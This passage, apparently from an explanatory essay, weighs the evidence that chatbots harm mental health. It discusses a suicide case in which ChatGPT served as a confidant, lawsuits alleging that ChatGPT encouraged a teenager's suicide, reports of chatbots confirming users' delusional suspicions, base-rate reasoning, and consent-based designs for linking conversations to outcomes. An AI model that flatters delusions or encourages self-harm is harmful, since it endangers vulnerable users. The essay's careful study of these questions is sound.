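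A survey that asked about results would also have trouble showing whether the advice caused them. A person whose relationship ended after they took a chatbot's advice might blame the chatbot, or feel grateful to it, without knowing whether the relationship would have lasted without the advice.

### Deaths and delusions

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health analyst, died by suicide in New York State in February 2025. Her parents knew that she was anxious and depressed, but neither they nor her best friend knew how serious it was, and her therapist did not know that she was suicidal. Months later, the friend found a long exchange on Rottenberg's laptop with ChatGPT, which she had been using as a therapist called Harry. Her mother shared the nearly 1,800-page log with NPR for *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

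The log is strong evidence that Rottenberg told a chatbot things she kept from other people. It doesn't prove that ChatGPT contributed to her death. Without ChatGPT, she might have confided in her therapist, or in nobody. The April 2025 update can't have been a cause, because it came more than two months after she died.

Other families have gone to court. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes how the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. By February 2026, a court had combined several cases about ChatGPT and mental health into a single proceeding in California, without deciding whether any of the claims were true. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement, saying that the first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. As the defendant, it has an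 interest in saying so, but a complaint does give only one side.

An inquest can examine a death without a lawsuit. Reiter cites a March 2026 Guardian report on an inquest that heard evidence that a teenager had asked ChatGPT about suicide before he died. Evidence given at an inquest is not a finding, and coroners in England and Wales do not decide who is legally liable.

Reports of delusions are even harder to interpret. Mills Rodrigo describes a father of three who became convinced that he had discovered a major threat to Canada's national security. ChatGPT users describe their own delusions in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. The accounts resemble the conversations in which Claude confirmed users' suspicions, so the pattern is plausible. But a person who is becoming unwell may also spend more time with a chatbot, and establishing which came first would take a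 careful medical history.

A single case can be persuasive when the harm is rare and has a specific cause. One example is the case of the man who was poisoned after replacing his table salt with sodium bromide, which few people eat for any other reason. Single cases are less persuasive for suicide and psychosis, which have many causes and also occur among people who have never used a chatbot.

Case reports also have no denominator. At roughly the worldwide suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 people a year, about 90,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users in 2026 would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Some of them would have written to it about their distress. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the rate by 5%, there would be 4,500 more or fewer deaths a year. The press could report similar cases either way, and people helped by a conversation would rarely appear in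 the news.

These reports are still valuable because they reveal dangers that nobody was measuring. Rottenberg's case suggests that researchers should check whether people who confide in an assistant become less likely to tell a friend or a doctor. A trial that recorded only mood could miss this.

### Connecting conversations to later outcomes

Researchers would have to link a conversation to a separate record, such as a follow-up questionnaire or a hospital admission, to find out what happened afterwards. Only the companies hold the conversations, and Mills Rodrigo blames their secrecy for much of what is still unknown about chatbots' effects on mental health. But publishing the logs would be a bad solution, because it would expose things people have told nobody else.

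Users would need to give specific consent, because accepting a chatbot's terms of service does not amount to permission to look up their medical records. They would also need to give it early, because a user may later die or have a psychotic episode that leaves them unable to consent. Teenagers would normally need a parent's permission, and asking for it could reveal something they had kept private. Conversations also contain details about partners, relatives and colleagues who never agreed to take part.

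Researchers could limit how much of the volunteers' data anyone sees. The company could send an independent body only a severity rating for each volunteer, and a hospital could report only whether that person was admitted. The independent body would match the two and remove the names. Anthropic's study already used software that summarised groups of conversations, so the researchers didn't have to read individual ones. Some people might still be identifiable, since a small town may have only one teenager admitted to hospital in a given week.

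The company would also have to keep the ratings long enough for a harm to appear. Anthropic retains ordinary conversations for only a limited time, which protects privacy but prevents researchers from rereading them years later. Keeping the rating and deleting the text would be a reasonable compromise, although researchers could no longer check whether the rating was right.

Observing users may change what they write. A user who knows that researchers are watching might not mention suicide. If the researchers notice someone in danger, they have to try to help, even if this makes the assistant's own effect harder to measure.

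Linked records would still not show whether the assistant caused harm, because people who are already struggling may use an assistant more and fare worse afterwards. An A/B test could solve this. A company with hundreds of millions of users might also find enough volunteers to detect harms too rare for an ordinary trial. If volunteers in OpenAI's April 2025 test had answered questions a month later, the company could have compared how many in each group had quit a job or fallen out with a relative.
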